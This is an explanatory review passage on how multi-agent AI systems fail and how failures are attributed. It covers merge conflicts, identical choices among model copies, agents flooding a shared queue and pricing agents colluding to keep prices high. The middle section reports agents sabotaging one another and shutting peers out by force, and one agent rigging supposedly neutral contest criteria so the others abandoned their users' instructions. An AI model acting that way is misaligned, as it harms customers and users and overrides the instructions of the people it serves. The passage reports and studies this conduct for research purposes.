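In one failed run, agent B rewrote part of a module that agent A was also changing, and told A that the merge "should combine our changes cleanly". Git reported no conflicts, but the merged program was missing A's new functions and failed when it tried to load them. B had wrongly predicted the result of the merge, which is the kind of failure that Sapkota and colleagues describe.

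In another case, agent A warned agent B that adding A's section of code to B's own version would cause a conflict. B added the section anyway, with a mistake in it. The merge kept B's version, and A's tests failed. B had received the correct prediction, so either it didn't believe A or it didn't act on what it had read.

The category of wrong expectations covers both kinds of case, so the 42% is not an estimate of how often agents mispredict effects. It also comes only from failed runs, and agents in successful runs may have held wrong expectations just as often but been lucky. The researchers checked their labels for visible symptoms against human judgement and found 96% agreement, but they report no such check for the underlying causes. Even if the whole 42% counted as mispredicted effects, more than half of the failures they reviewed had some other main cause.

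Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may encourage agents to disregard what their partners report. A model that talks to strangers learns to be wary of claims it can't check, and these agents worked on separate copies of the code, so they couldn't check each other's work. This explanation is plausible but untested. In Xie and colleagues' experiments with planted errors, agents accepted unsupported claims far too easily, so a general distrust of other agents can't be the full explanation.

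In a small CooperBench experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each agent's part succeeded independently, the two-agent result would imply a success rate of √0.686, or 82.8%, for each part. Three agents would then succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual results were clearly worse, which suggests that interaction between agents lowered success more than their number alone would.

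One likely reason is that each new agent can clash with every agent already there. Two agents form one pair, three agents form three pairs and four form six. If each pair independently had a 68.6% chance of fitting together, success would fall to 32% with three agents and 10% with four. The actual results lie between the two calculations. Failures therefore grew faster than the number of agents, but this could happen without any agent reasoning worse in a larger group. The researchers also don't report how a single agent did with three or four features, and it might have struggled too.

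### Conflicts in real pull requests

Both benchmarks use tasks chosen because they are likely to conflict, so they don't measure how often agents interfere with each other in practice. Public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, give some idea. Agents there submit their work as pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project.

In *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) tried to merge pairs of pull requests that agents had open at the same time. Of the 115 pairs from different products, such as Claude Code and Devin, 48 conflicted (41.7%), compared with 119 of the 601 pairs from the same product (19.8%).

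The researchers don't claim that agents from different companies work badly together. Their sample deliberately included far more mixed pairs than a random sample would, and the two groups came from different mixes of projects. Some projects have more conflicts than others, regardless of who writes the code.

The researchers therefore compared the two kinds of pair on the 60 projects where they had tested both. The mixed pair conflicted in 26 of these projects and the same-product pair in 17. In 15 projects only the mixed pair conflicted, and in 6 only the same-product pair did. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

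The mix of products also affects the conflict rate, because some products' pull requests conflict more often than others, even when both pull requests come from the same product. These same-product rates alone would predict conflicts in 37.4% of the mixed pairs, close to the 41.7% observed. Mixing products may still raise the conflict rate slightly, but showing this would take a larger matched sample.

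In 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs, the two agents' lists of changed files did not overlap. This is possible because each list compares a pull request with the version of the project it started from, while Git compares both pull requests with their last common ancestor, which may be older. If one agent started from a more recent version, its side of the merge also contains everything that other people changed in between.

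To check this explanation, the researchers tried to rebuild both agents' edits on the common ancestor. They succeeded for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 merged without conflict. So in at least 48 of the 167 conflicts, or 29%, the agents' own edits were compatible. The agents would have avoided these conflicts by starting from the same version, but not by predicting each other's edits better.

The researchers also gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the lists of changed files and asked it to predict which pairs would conflict. It identified 92% of the conflicts where the lists overlapped but only 2 of the 79 where they did not. It had no information about the projects' history, so even a perfect reasoner would have struggled to predict those 79.

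These figures cover only conflicts in the text. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026), an earlier study by the same three researchers, distinguishes two other kinds. In a build conflict, the changes merge, but the resulting program fails to compile or fails automatic checks on its code. In a semantic conflict, the program runs but behaves wrongly, like the one with outdated prices.

All three have many opportunities to occur. Subramanian and colleagues cite the earlier study's finding that 79.4% of 33,596 pull requests by agents were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same project. Most pairs of simultaneous pull requests probably do not change the same files, since only 7.4% of the pairs in a larger collection had any changed files in common.

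### Avoiding conflict by not sharing files

Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm had a forum and a shared code repository. In some runs the agents formed their own teams, in others the researchers set the teams, and in others one agent acted as chief executive. How the agents were organized made little difference, and the games were bad in every case.

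Swarms of 80 agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them. Many of the pull requests conflicted with each other, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents based on the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs.

They did so mainly by staying out of each other's files. Anthropic measured the share of code in each agent's files that other agents had written, giving more weight to the files the agent had worked on most. This share was very low for the typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent. Sonnet 5 was the only model that had a relatively high share and still merged most of its pull requests.

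Anthropic says Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview solve the problem "only by hardly working together at all". That seems a little harsh. Human programmers also divide a project into parts with different owners, and an agent that correctly predicts that editing another agent's file will cause a conflict has a good reason to leave it alone. But the same behaviour could come from a habit of creating new files, without the agent predicting any conflict.

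Agents that work in separate files can still write parts that don't fit together. In 53% of ParallACT's failures on complementary pairs, the code merged without a conflict, but the parts were inconsistent in something such as a name or data format. If one agent writes the combat system and another writes the inventory, they still have to agree on how the program represents a sword. Merge rates don't measure whether they agreed. The quality of the games might have been better evidence, but all the games were too poor to show whether Sonnet 5's way of working produced a better program.

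## Identical choices and conflict among agents in a shared environment

Agents can avoid conflicts by working on different files, but agents built on the same language model often make the same choices. In an early version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 such agents at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents wrote short fiction on any subject they liked, and several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

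This can happen without any agent influencing another. The agents ran on the same model with much the same instructions, and these common causes shaped all their choices. If an experimenter had made one of the 18 pick another name, the other 17 would presumably still have picked "mvp-game-loop". Changing the instructions that every agent read could have changed all 18 names. The four routes of influence described earlier don't cover such a case, because each starts with one agent doing something to another.

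Similar behaviour points to a common cause only if the agents can't affect each other, which is hard to guarantee. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate influenced one another through an unplanned channel.

### Four agents and one number

The best evidence for a common cause comes from changing it and observing the effect. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, did this with groups of four agents that could not communicate. Each agent chose whether to participate in an activity, and the group's goal was for a third of its members to participate. The group's loss was (f − 1/3)², where f is the fraction that participated.

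If each of the four agents participates independently with probability 1/3, the average loss is 0.056. If all four always make the same choice and participate a third of the time, the average loss is 0.222. Each agent participates with the same probability in both cases, so a developer who tested one agent at a time would see no difference.

The researchers varied one line of the prompt, which gave each agent a long identifying number with no bearing on the task. When each agent had a separate random identifier, groups of GPT-6 Sol agents and groups of Gemini 3.8 Flash agents had losses between 0.041 and 0.051. When all four agents had the same identifier, they made the same choice in 91% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of Gemini groups. If the agents had chosen independently, they would have all made the same choice in 19% and 22% of groups. The loss rose to 0.21 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.19 for Gemini,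 worse than the 0.111 a group would get if nobody ever participated.

The models were mostly using the identifier as a random number and participating if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. That is a sensible way for one agent to participate a third of the time, but four agents that apply it to the same number will all make the same choice. Different identifiers don't always help either. One common type starts with its creation time, and identifiers of this type created in the same millisecond were all low, so over 90% of the agents that had them participated.

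Ezaki and colleagues also told agents to choose at random and independently of each other. Groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous 61% of the time with GPT-6 Sol and 69% with Gemini, compared with 18% and 40% for independent choices. GPT-6 Luna depended less on the identifier. Even without the instruction to choose randomly and independently, groups of Luna agents with a shared identifier were unanimous only 33% of the time.

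### Why an agent can miss the coincidence

Identical choices do more damage when the agents compete for something scarce. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that sent requests 30 times per second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests.

Suppose that two copies of an agent share a queue and choose at the same time whether to send a few requests or flood it. The table shows how many of its jobs the queue accepts, with invented numbers:

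| | The other copy sends few | The other copy floods |
|---|---|---|
| This copy sends few | 10 | 2 |
| This copy floods | 15 | 4 |

Flooding the queue is better for an agent whatever the other copy does, and neither copy's choice affects the other's. An agent that considers only the effects of its own action will therefore flood. Its copy will do the same, and each will get 4 jobs accepted instead of 10.

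Neither agent has mispredicted an effect, since an agent would get 15 jobs accepted if it flooded the queue while the other held back. But that outcome is unlikely because the other copy is making the same calculation. The agent's own choice is evidence of what its copy will choose, even though it doesn't cause that choice. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a class of problems in which an action provides evidence about the world beyond its causal effect, and gives a prisoner's dilemma between twins as one example.

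Let r be the probability that the two copies choose alike. The average number of accepted jobs, given each choice, is:

Send few: 10r + 2(1 − r)

Flood: 4r + 15(1 − r)

The first is larger when r is above 13/19, or about 68%. An agent that used these figures would hold back if it thought its copy was that similar to itself.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should hold back when it shares a queue with an identical copy. According to causal decision theory, it should flood the queue, because holding back would not make the other copy hold back. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) argues that an agent should cooperate with a perfect twin because both follow the same course of reasoning. A developer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because they can intervene on the common cause by editing the instructions that both copies read. The developer can therefore choose between 10 jobs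 each and 4 jobs each.

A better causal model could still help the agents foresee the problem if it included their shared language model and instructions as causes of every agent's choices. Each agent would also need to know that the others are copies of it. Sapkota and colleagues describe a different weakness, in which agents fail to anticipate how their own actions affect others.

Common causes probably don't fully explain the agents' behavior in Anthropic's queue. Agents whose requests failed may have sent more of them because other agents were crowding them out, which is influence through the shared environment. The figures are better evidence of wasted requests than of lost jobs, because they don't show how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had sent fewer requests.

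People often do better in this kind of situation. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes experiments in which people decide at the same time whether to enter a market with limited room. The number of entrants settles near the market's capacity, although each person's choice is hard to predict.

### Differing on purpose

Rewarding different answers made copies of a language model choose alike less often, but they still matched more often than people did. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave 16 language models and 301 people tasks such as naming a city or a colour. When there was no reward for matching or differing, two copies of a model gave the same answer 58% of the time, compared with 14% for two people. When the instructions rewarded different answers, the figures fell to 27% for copies and 4% for people.

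The models' written reasoning often contained the right strategy, which was to pick something obscure. But two copies that both look for an obscure city may find the same one. Pairs of different models gave the same answer only 9% of the time under these instructions, so some of the problem came from the models being copies. Telling a model that it was facing a copy of itself made little difference on average. Having the model list many possible answers and then pick one at random helped more.

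These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at making different choices from each other. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents that they ran on the same model and had them play various single-round games without communicating. On the researchers' scale, 1 is the best joint result, −1 is the worst, and 0 is what independent players would get in a standard equilibrium. In games where both players gain by choosing differently, several small open-weight models scored below −0.5, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

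Two agents that follow the same rule with the same information can't score that high, because with two options they would differ at most half the time. The GPT-5.6 Luna agents must have used some difference between them, most likely that the researchers queried one as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test this model in larger groups, where the open-weight models mostly did much worse.

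### Five agents and five forks

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) turns the dining philosophers, a classic computing problem, into a test of simultaneous choice over scarce resources. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both forks next to it to eat. If all five pick up their left fork, nobody can eat and the group is deadlocked. The benchmark also counts a run as deadlocked if time runs out before everyone has eaten enough.

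When the agents acted at the same time without messages, the share of deadlocked runs ranged from 25% for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program that chose its actions at random deadlocked in only 13.3% of runs. The researchers then changed the conditions for Gemini, with 20 or 30 runs of each:

| Conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Deadlocked runs |
|---|---|
| No messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% |
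| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| No messages, told to think about what the others will do | 5% |
| No messages, given a rule for which fork to take first | 0% |
| No messages, agents act one after another | 0% |

One round of messages hardly helped, probably because all the agents announced their plans at once and had to act before they could respond to each other. With three rounds, they could agree that some of them would wait. They did what they had announced about 76% of the time.

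The effect of telling the agents to think about the others is the most relevant result for the 2025 claim. The instruction gave them no new information and no rule to follow, yet deadlocks almost disappeared. This suggests that the agents could anticipate each other but didn't unless told to, and that this failure to anticipate caused most of the deadlocks. But the instruction may only have made the agents' behaviour more varied, and the random program shows that varied behaviour prevents most deadlocks without any understanding. One could distinguish these explanations by asking each agent to predict its neighbours' next actions and checking the predictions.

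Hasan and BusiReddyGari's results for Gemini show that the arrangement matters a great deal to whether a model coordinates. But they go too far in concluding that the arrangement determines this and the model's capability does not. GPT-5.2 deadlocked far less often than Gemini under identical conditions, and the gap is too large to be due to chance.

### Prices that match

Agents can also coordinate well in ways that harm other people. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell goods, with each agent paying the same wholesale price and trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

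Suppose two sellers pay 10 per unit for a product, charge 15 and split ten customers equally each round, so each earns 25 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 14 gets all the customers and earns 40 that round, but if its rival matches the cut from the next round on, each then earns 20 per round. Over n rounds, a seller earns 25n if both keep the price at 15, and 40 + 20(n − 1) if it cuts the price in the first round. Keeping the price at 15 is therefore more profitable if there are more than four rounds.

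Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, write that language-model agents may pass up a profitable price cut because they expect it to lower their rival's future prices. A seller that predicts this response correctly has a reason not to compete, so a better causal model could make things worse for customers. High prices don't require good forecasts, however. Most of the simpler learning programs the researchers tested ended up with prices near cost, but one, called UCB, kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself, without forecasting how its rival would respond.

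The outcome may also depend on what the agents see. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents that saw the full history of their rivals' prices and set a new price every round could keep prices above the competitive level. Other agents saw summaries of their own profits and chose a range of prices to draw from over the next 25 rounds, and their prices moved towards the competitive level. The two designs differ in several ways, so the experiments don't show which difference caused the result.

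Instructions also affect the prices agents set. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier work that compared two prompts, neither of which told agents to collude. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but higher with the prompt that emphasised long-run profit, even though the agents given that prompt understood that lower prices would sell more. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a plain instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost. Pairing agents that differed from each other also weakened collusion, although differences in model size alone did little.

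### Three languages for one program

In Anthropic's migration experiment, agents formed a false belief about why their work kept failing. Three copies of the same Claude model shared a machine, and each had to rewrite a program in a different programming language. Nobody told them about each other. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, and each run lasted up to four hours.

Each agent found that something kept undoing its work. The other agents were undoing it by following their own instructions, but agents based on every model quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other and protect their own work, and became more aggressive as the conflict went on.

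How the runs ended depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, meaning all three agents agreed to a resolution. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent shutting the others out, or never settled. In some other runs, all but one agent gave up. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

More capable models did not reliably cooperate earlier. Agents based on the Mythos models often won by force before they made peace, and Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action faster.

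A simpler explanation for the conflict is that the agents' instructions were incompatible. They could not all succeed, because they could not replace one program with three different ones. Even an agent with a perfect causal model could have done no better than to stop and ask a human which language to use. But the incompatible instructions don't explain why the runs ended so differently, since every model faced the same conflict.

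The initial mistake doesn't explain the difference either, because all the models made it. The outcome seems to have depended on whether the agents later corrected it and what they did then. In many of the runs that ended well, agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions. They undid the damage, left written apologies and asked for a human to step in.

Whatever was undoing an agent's work was also building a version of the same program in another language. A colleague with different instructions would have much more reason to do that than a saboteur would. An agent that asked what could explain both observations might have worked out the true cause before it retaliated.

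Retaliation also made the false belief come true. Once one agent sabotaged another on purpose, the second was right to think that someone was obstructing it, and all the agents had more evidence of hostility. This would not have happened to an agent working alone. It resembles the amplification that Sapkota and colleagues describe more closely than most of the failures covered so far, because the agents' mistake changed the environment in a way that supported it.

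Still, a correct belief did not guarantee restraint. One Mythos Preview agent noted that the others might be "real colleagues" whom force could harm, and considered using force anyway. As in the earlier example of two jobs on a shared server, an experimenter could separate the effects of belief and choice by supplying the missing fact. Here, the experimenter would tell the agents that two other agents had legitimate instructions to use different languages, then see whether the agents still fought.

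Agents that reached a truce didn't always serve their users well. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest over which language produced the fastest program. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions, although no human had chosen between the languages.

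## Finding which agent's action caused a failure

Researchers explained many of these failures by reading traces, which is slow and can lead to disagreement. Several groups have tried to automate this task, known as failure attribution. Given the trace of a failed run, a program must identify the agent responsible and the decisive error, which is the step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

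The agent that reports a problem often didn't cause it. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the last agent reports that a web search found nothing because an earlier agent wrote too narrow a query. Rewriting the last agent's instructions would not fix the failure.

Attributing a failure to an agent's action is different from sorting failures into types. The best-known catalogue of types is by Cemri and colleagues (2025). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that they organised 1,642 traces from seven frameworks into 14 failure modes. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the three groups of modes: problems of system design, such as having no rule for when to stop; breakdowns between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input; and missing or mistaken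 checks of the results.

A developer can use a catalogue like this to learn what kinds of mistake to look for, but not to determine which mistake caused a particular failure. For example, an agent may ignore another agent's message in a run that fails for an unrelated reason. The list also depends on the systems studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that three of the 14 failure modes, including loss of the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

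### The first benchmark

The usual definition of a decisive error comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). A mistaken step in a failed run is decisive if the run would succeed once that step was replaced with a correct action, with everything before it kept the same and later steps allowed to change in response. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive error.

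The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these, 126 runs come from systems assembled by an algorithm and average about nine steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed, general-purpose team of agents, and average about 52 steps.

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled these by discussion. They judged each case by reading the log and visiting the websites the agents had used, so the labels are estimates of what a correction would have done.

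The researchers then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same task. It identified the right agent most often, 53.5% of the time, when it read the whole log at once. It identified the right step most often, but only 14.2% of the time, when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. Random guessing would identify the right step 11.6% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of system.

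*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a program can name the right agent but choose the wrong one of that agent's steps, so a higher score for naming agents doesn't always come with a higher score for choosing steps. GPT-4o got its best score for agents and its worst for steps when it read the whole log.

Even these poor results could be useful when combined across runs. All the methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often in the Magentic-One runs, and a developer may care more about that than about any single run.

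### Judging the log

*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentLocate, in which a language model acts as a judge, reading a log and naming an agent and a step as the cause of a failure. Three evaluators, which run on the same model but have differently worded prompts, read the log and the judge's answer. Each gives its own answer, a reason and a confidence between 0 and 1. The program adds up the confidence for each answer and selects the one with the highest total. It then trains the judge on these exchanges, and the trained judge makes the final diagnosis on new runs.

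On the shorter Who&When runs, AgentLocate named the right agent in 69.05% of runs and the right step in 38.10%, using a small open-weight model and without seeing the correct answers to the tasks. The scores for these runs are all multiples of 1/42, which suggests a test set of only 42 runs. If so, a single run changes a score by 2.4 percentage points.

AgentLocate never reruns the agents with a corrected step. The judge only reasons about what would have happened, which can leave it unclear whether the correction would have prevented the failure. In one run, a user wanted to know how much someone could earn by collecting bottles, using prices from Wikipedia. One agent repeatedly failed to find a price, and a validation agent then assumed one. The assumption was labeled as the decisive error. This is right only if the run would have succeeded without the assumption, which depends on whether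 the agents could have found the price at all.

Xia and colleagues also found that the judges often wrongly attributed failures to agents that check or retrieve information late in a run, when earlier mistakes first become visible. These agents are also among the most common actual causes of failure, so a judge that has only learned to pick them will often be right.

### Searching a graph of the run

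A long log contains many small slips that other agents later repair. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate these from the decisive error by working out how the steps depended on each other. A language model first lists the steps that look wrong. It then draws an arrow from an earlier step to a later one if it judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The model uses this graph to propose a decisive error.

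A second stage checks the proposal. The model writes a corrected version of the whole trace. For each step i, the program joins the corrected steps up to i to the original steps after i, and a model predicts what answer this mixed trace would lead to. The program scores the prediction by how close it is in meaning to the correct answer. Step i gets credit for the difference it makes:

credit for step i = score with steps 1 to i corrected − score with steps 1 to i − 1 corrected

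The program starts from the proposed error and follows the arrows forwards and backwards for as long as it finds steps with positive credit. A model then picks the decisive error from the steps the program collected.

In one run, the agents had to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8 a browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators, and at step 9 the orchestrator passed them on without checking them. At step 12 an assistant made up a solution from them. The team answered "k", but the correct answer was a backtick. The failure-attribution program picked step 12 as the cause because it estimated that correcting step 8 or 9 would help but not fully repair the run.

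That estimate is doubtful because the agents took the later steps in a mixed trace after reading the incomplete definitions. With complete definitions, the assistant might not have made anything up, but only a rerun could show this. Wang and colleagues call their method "causal-inspired", which is fair because both the arrows and the outcomes come from a language model's judgment. The second stage raised average accuracy from 30.05% to 32.74% and increased the running time from about 32 to 300 seconds.

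Ma and colleagues also build a graph, but they reverse its arrows. If agent A sends data to agent B, they draw the arrow from B to A. They correctly explain that poor work by A causes poor work by B, but that is a reason to draw the arrow from A to B. Their "causal" graph therefore points from effects to causes, and using it to predict what an intervention would change would give wrong answers. The reversal may still help trace a problem back to its source, since accuracy on the shorter runs fell from 36.2% to 28.1% without it.

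They tested their diagnoses by intervening in 50 failed runs. GPT-4o rewrote the step that the method had identified, and the agents continued from there. The agents then succeeded 37.8% of the time, compared with 18.3% after a random change and 15.4% with no repair. This shows that the diagnosis and repair together were useful, but not that the method had found the right step, because a random change is likely to be worse than a considered one wherever it is made. A better comparison would have GPT-4o carefully improve a step chosen at random.

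The table shows how often various methods found the right step in Who&When:

| Method | Shorter runs | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o reading one step at a time, given the correct answer (2025) | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Reversed graph (2025) | 36.2% | 18.2% |
| Six newer models reading one step at a time, average (2026) | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| DCFA with the same six models, average (2026) | 44.8% | 20.7% |
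| DCFA with the best model for each column (2026) | 53.2% | 24.1% |

The gain from the reversed graph is uncertain. Ma and colleagues set aside a tenth of the benchmark (about 18 runs) for testing, but their figures for rival methods are identical to those published for the full benchmark.

Several papers from late 2026 report higher scores, partly on other tests. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that removes irrelevant steps before another program diagnoses the failure. It reached 50.0% for steps and 72.3% for agents. *BLADE* (2026) averaged 57.6% for steps over five sets of runs, but giving a model the whole log already scored 52.0% on those sets. Most of BLADE's improvement over the 14.2% of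 2025 must therefore come from better models or easier runs rather than the new method.

### Changing a step and continuing the run

The definition of a decisive error describes an intervention, so the obvious way to find one is to carry out that intervention. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an analyser agent that sees the failed run, any error messages and the correct answer. The analyser makes a small correction to the first step, without giving away the solution, and the agents continue from there. If they still fail, it restores the original first step and corrects the second, and so on. The first step whose correction leads to success is the decisive error. *AgenTracer* also damages steps in successful runs and keeps the runs that then fail.

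This produced more than 2,000 labelled runs, which they used to train a small model. The interventions only provide training data, and the trained model diagnoses failures from logs alone. Its feedback improved the performance of existing multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. Xia and colleagues had less success with the method on other models, where it found the right step in at most 11.9% of the shorter Who&When runs.

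Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, give each step a responsibility score. A language model proposes K replacements for step i, and the program recomputes the rest of the run after each. The score is:

CRS(i) = 1 if at least one of the K replacements leads to success, otherwise 0

With K set to 3, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. These were runs by single agents, not teams.

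A score of 1 is weaker evidence of a cause than it looks, because language models don't act the same way every time. Suppose a failed run would succeed 15% of the time if the agent tried again from a certain step. Three replacement actions that fix nothing would then produce at least one success 39% of the time (1 − 0.85³). The risk of such a chance success is smaller where a program can recompute the result exactly, as in some of the coding tasks.

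Replacing a step can also rescue a run even if the original step wasn't wrong. In the purchasing case from the beginning, the deciding agent could have prevented the unsafe order by asking for the test report. Its step would score 1, and so would the checking agent's approval. A developer can use these scores to find where to stop such failures, but they don't establish which agent caused this one.

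The prompt that asks for replacements includes the correct answer and an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer made little difference in arithmetic and slightly helped in coding. But it lowered the share of failures repaired by 21 percentage points on a set of difficult web-search questions, where the full method had repaired only 21.9%. For such browsing tasks, the agent does not continue the repaired run, and a language model predicts whether it would succeed. The researchers checked 30 repairs by hand on each of two browsing benchmarks and found that about 91% and 86% were correct.

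*Causal Agent Replay* resamples a step from the same language model in the same situation, lets the agent continue, and repeats this many times. If the bad outcome becomes much rarer, the original choice at that step probably mattered. This method does not require knowing the correct action.

This creates a difficulty, because redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it. Suppose a support agent looks up an order, decides whether to give a refund, and writes a message to the customer. It wrongly decides to give a refund 30% of the time, whatever happened in the first step, and did so in this run. The share of bad outcomes would be:

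- 30% after redrawing the lookup, because the agent then makes the decision again
- 30% after redrawing the decision
- 100% after redrawing the message, because the refund has already gone out

The lookup appears to matter as much as the decision, even though the lookup did not affect the decision. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore selects the latest step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference, which here is the decision.

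The rule works well in this example, but the step it selects can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose a final check catches one bad refund in twenty. With few reruns, the check's effect would be indistinguishable from chance and the rule would select the decision, but with thousands the effect would be clear and the rule would select the check. Zhang, Yin and colleagues choose the earliest decisive error, so the two methods can select different steps even when both measure every effect correctly.

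*Causal Agent Replay* includes tests of its method on small artificial systems whose causes the programmer has set. The method correctly picked out the middle step in a three-step system where only that step mattered. This result confirms the calculation but is only weak evidence of how well the method works on long runs by real teams of agents.

### Two errors, each enough to cause failure

Finding the action that caused a failure is harder when a run has more than one serious error. Suppose agent A enters the wrong part number in an order, and agent B, working from a different document, enters the wrong delivery address. Either error is enough to make the order useless, so the run still fails if only one is corrected and succeeds if both are.

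Neither error is decisive if correcting a step changes only what follows from it. However, Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this means that B's unrelated error also disappears, A's error is decisive only because it came first.

The methods can also give different results. CausalFlow would give both steps a score of 0 if B makes the same mistake in every rerun, but A's step would score 1 if B happens to get the address right in any rerun. The credit formula in DCFA would give all the credit to B, because it corrects the steps in order and the run succeeds only after the second correction.

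Shapley values, from game theory, remove this dependence on order by averaging what each correction adds over every possible order of corrections. If we correct A first, A's correction adds nothing. If we correct B first, correcting A then turns failure into success, so A's correction adds 1. The average for A is one half, and by the same reasoning so is the average for B.

*Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values too, but tests them on the opposite case, in which the run fails only if both steps go wrong. Correcting either step is then enough:

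| Corrected | Either error ruins the order | Only both errors together ruin it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Fails | Fails |
| A only | Fails | Succeeds |
| B only | Fails | Succeeds |
| Both | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |

In the artificial test, each step goes wrong with probability 0.3. The failure is certain when the program keeps both errors, and its probability falls to 0.3², or 0.09, when the program redraws both steps. Each step should get half of the 0.91 difference, or 0.455, and the program's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45.

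The Shapley values are equal in both cases, so a developer can't use them to tell whether fixing one agent would be enough. To find out, the developer can count how many other steps need correcting before correcting A makes a difference. That count is one if either error alone ruins the order, and zero if it takes both errors.

Philosophers and computer scientists have long studied such cases under the name of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event rather than what generally causes events of that kind. Under the simplest test, something is a cause if the event would not have happened without it. By this test neither A nor B caused the failure, which can't be right.

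Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's 2005 account, which Bonagiri and colleagues cite as an inspiration, allows the same test under altered circumstances. Roughly, A's error caused the failure if both occurred and we can set some other variables so that the outcome depends on what A did. The failure must also persist under that setting as long as A's error remains. If we correct the address, the order fails with the wrong part number and succeeds with the right one, so A's error is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is B's. CausalFlow tests one step at a time and doesn't alter the circumstances in this way, so it implements only the simpler test.

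### Reruns, shared environments and disputed labels

Testing every step of a failed run takes a lot of computation. If the run has 50 steps and no correction works, the agents take 49 more steps after correcting the first step, 48 after correcting the second, and so on, for a total of 1,225. Three attempts at each step raise the total to 3,675. In a comparison by Xia and colleagues on the longer Who&When runs, AgenTracer took 6,752 seconds and cost $3.20, while AgentLocate took 315 seconds and cost $0.15. These figures include training.

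They also argue that replay is unstable because changing one step alters later prompts, tool results and the way agents coordinate, but an intervention is supposed to reveal these effects. If the outcome varies between reruns, the remedy is to do more of them and report the uncertainty. Bonagiri and colleagues repeated their repairs three times on 12 failed arithmetic runs, and the repair rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Setting a model to give its most likely answer doesn't remove all the variation, because a provider's hardware can produce slightly different results depending on what else it is processing.

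Shared environments are a more serious obstacle. An experimenter can restore an agent's text to an earlier point, but can't take back an email a customer has read or restore a website that has since changed. *Causal Agent Replay* uses simulated tools and excludes real ones with side effects. If other agents are still working, the queue or budget may also be different during a rerun, and the experimenter could mistake the effect of that difference for the effect of the correction.

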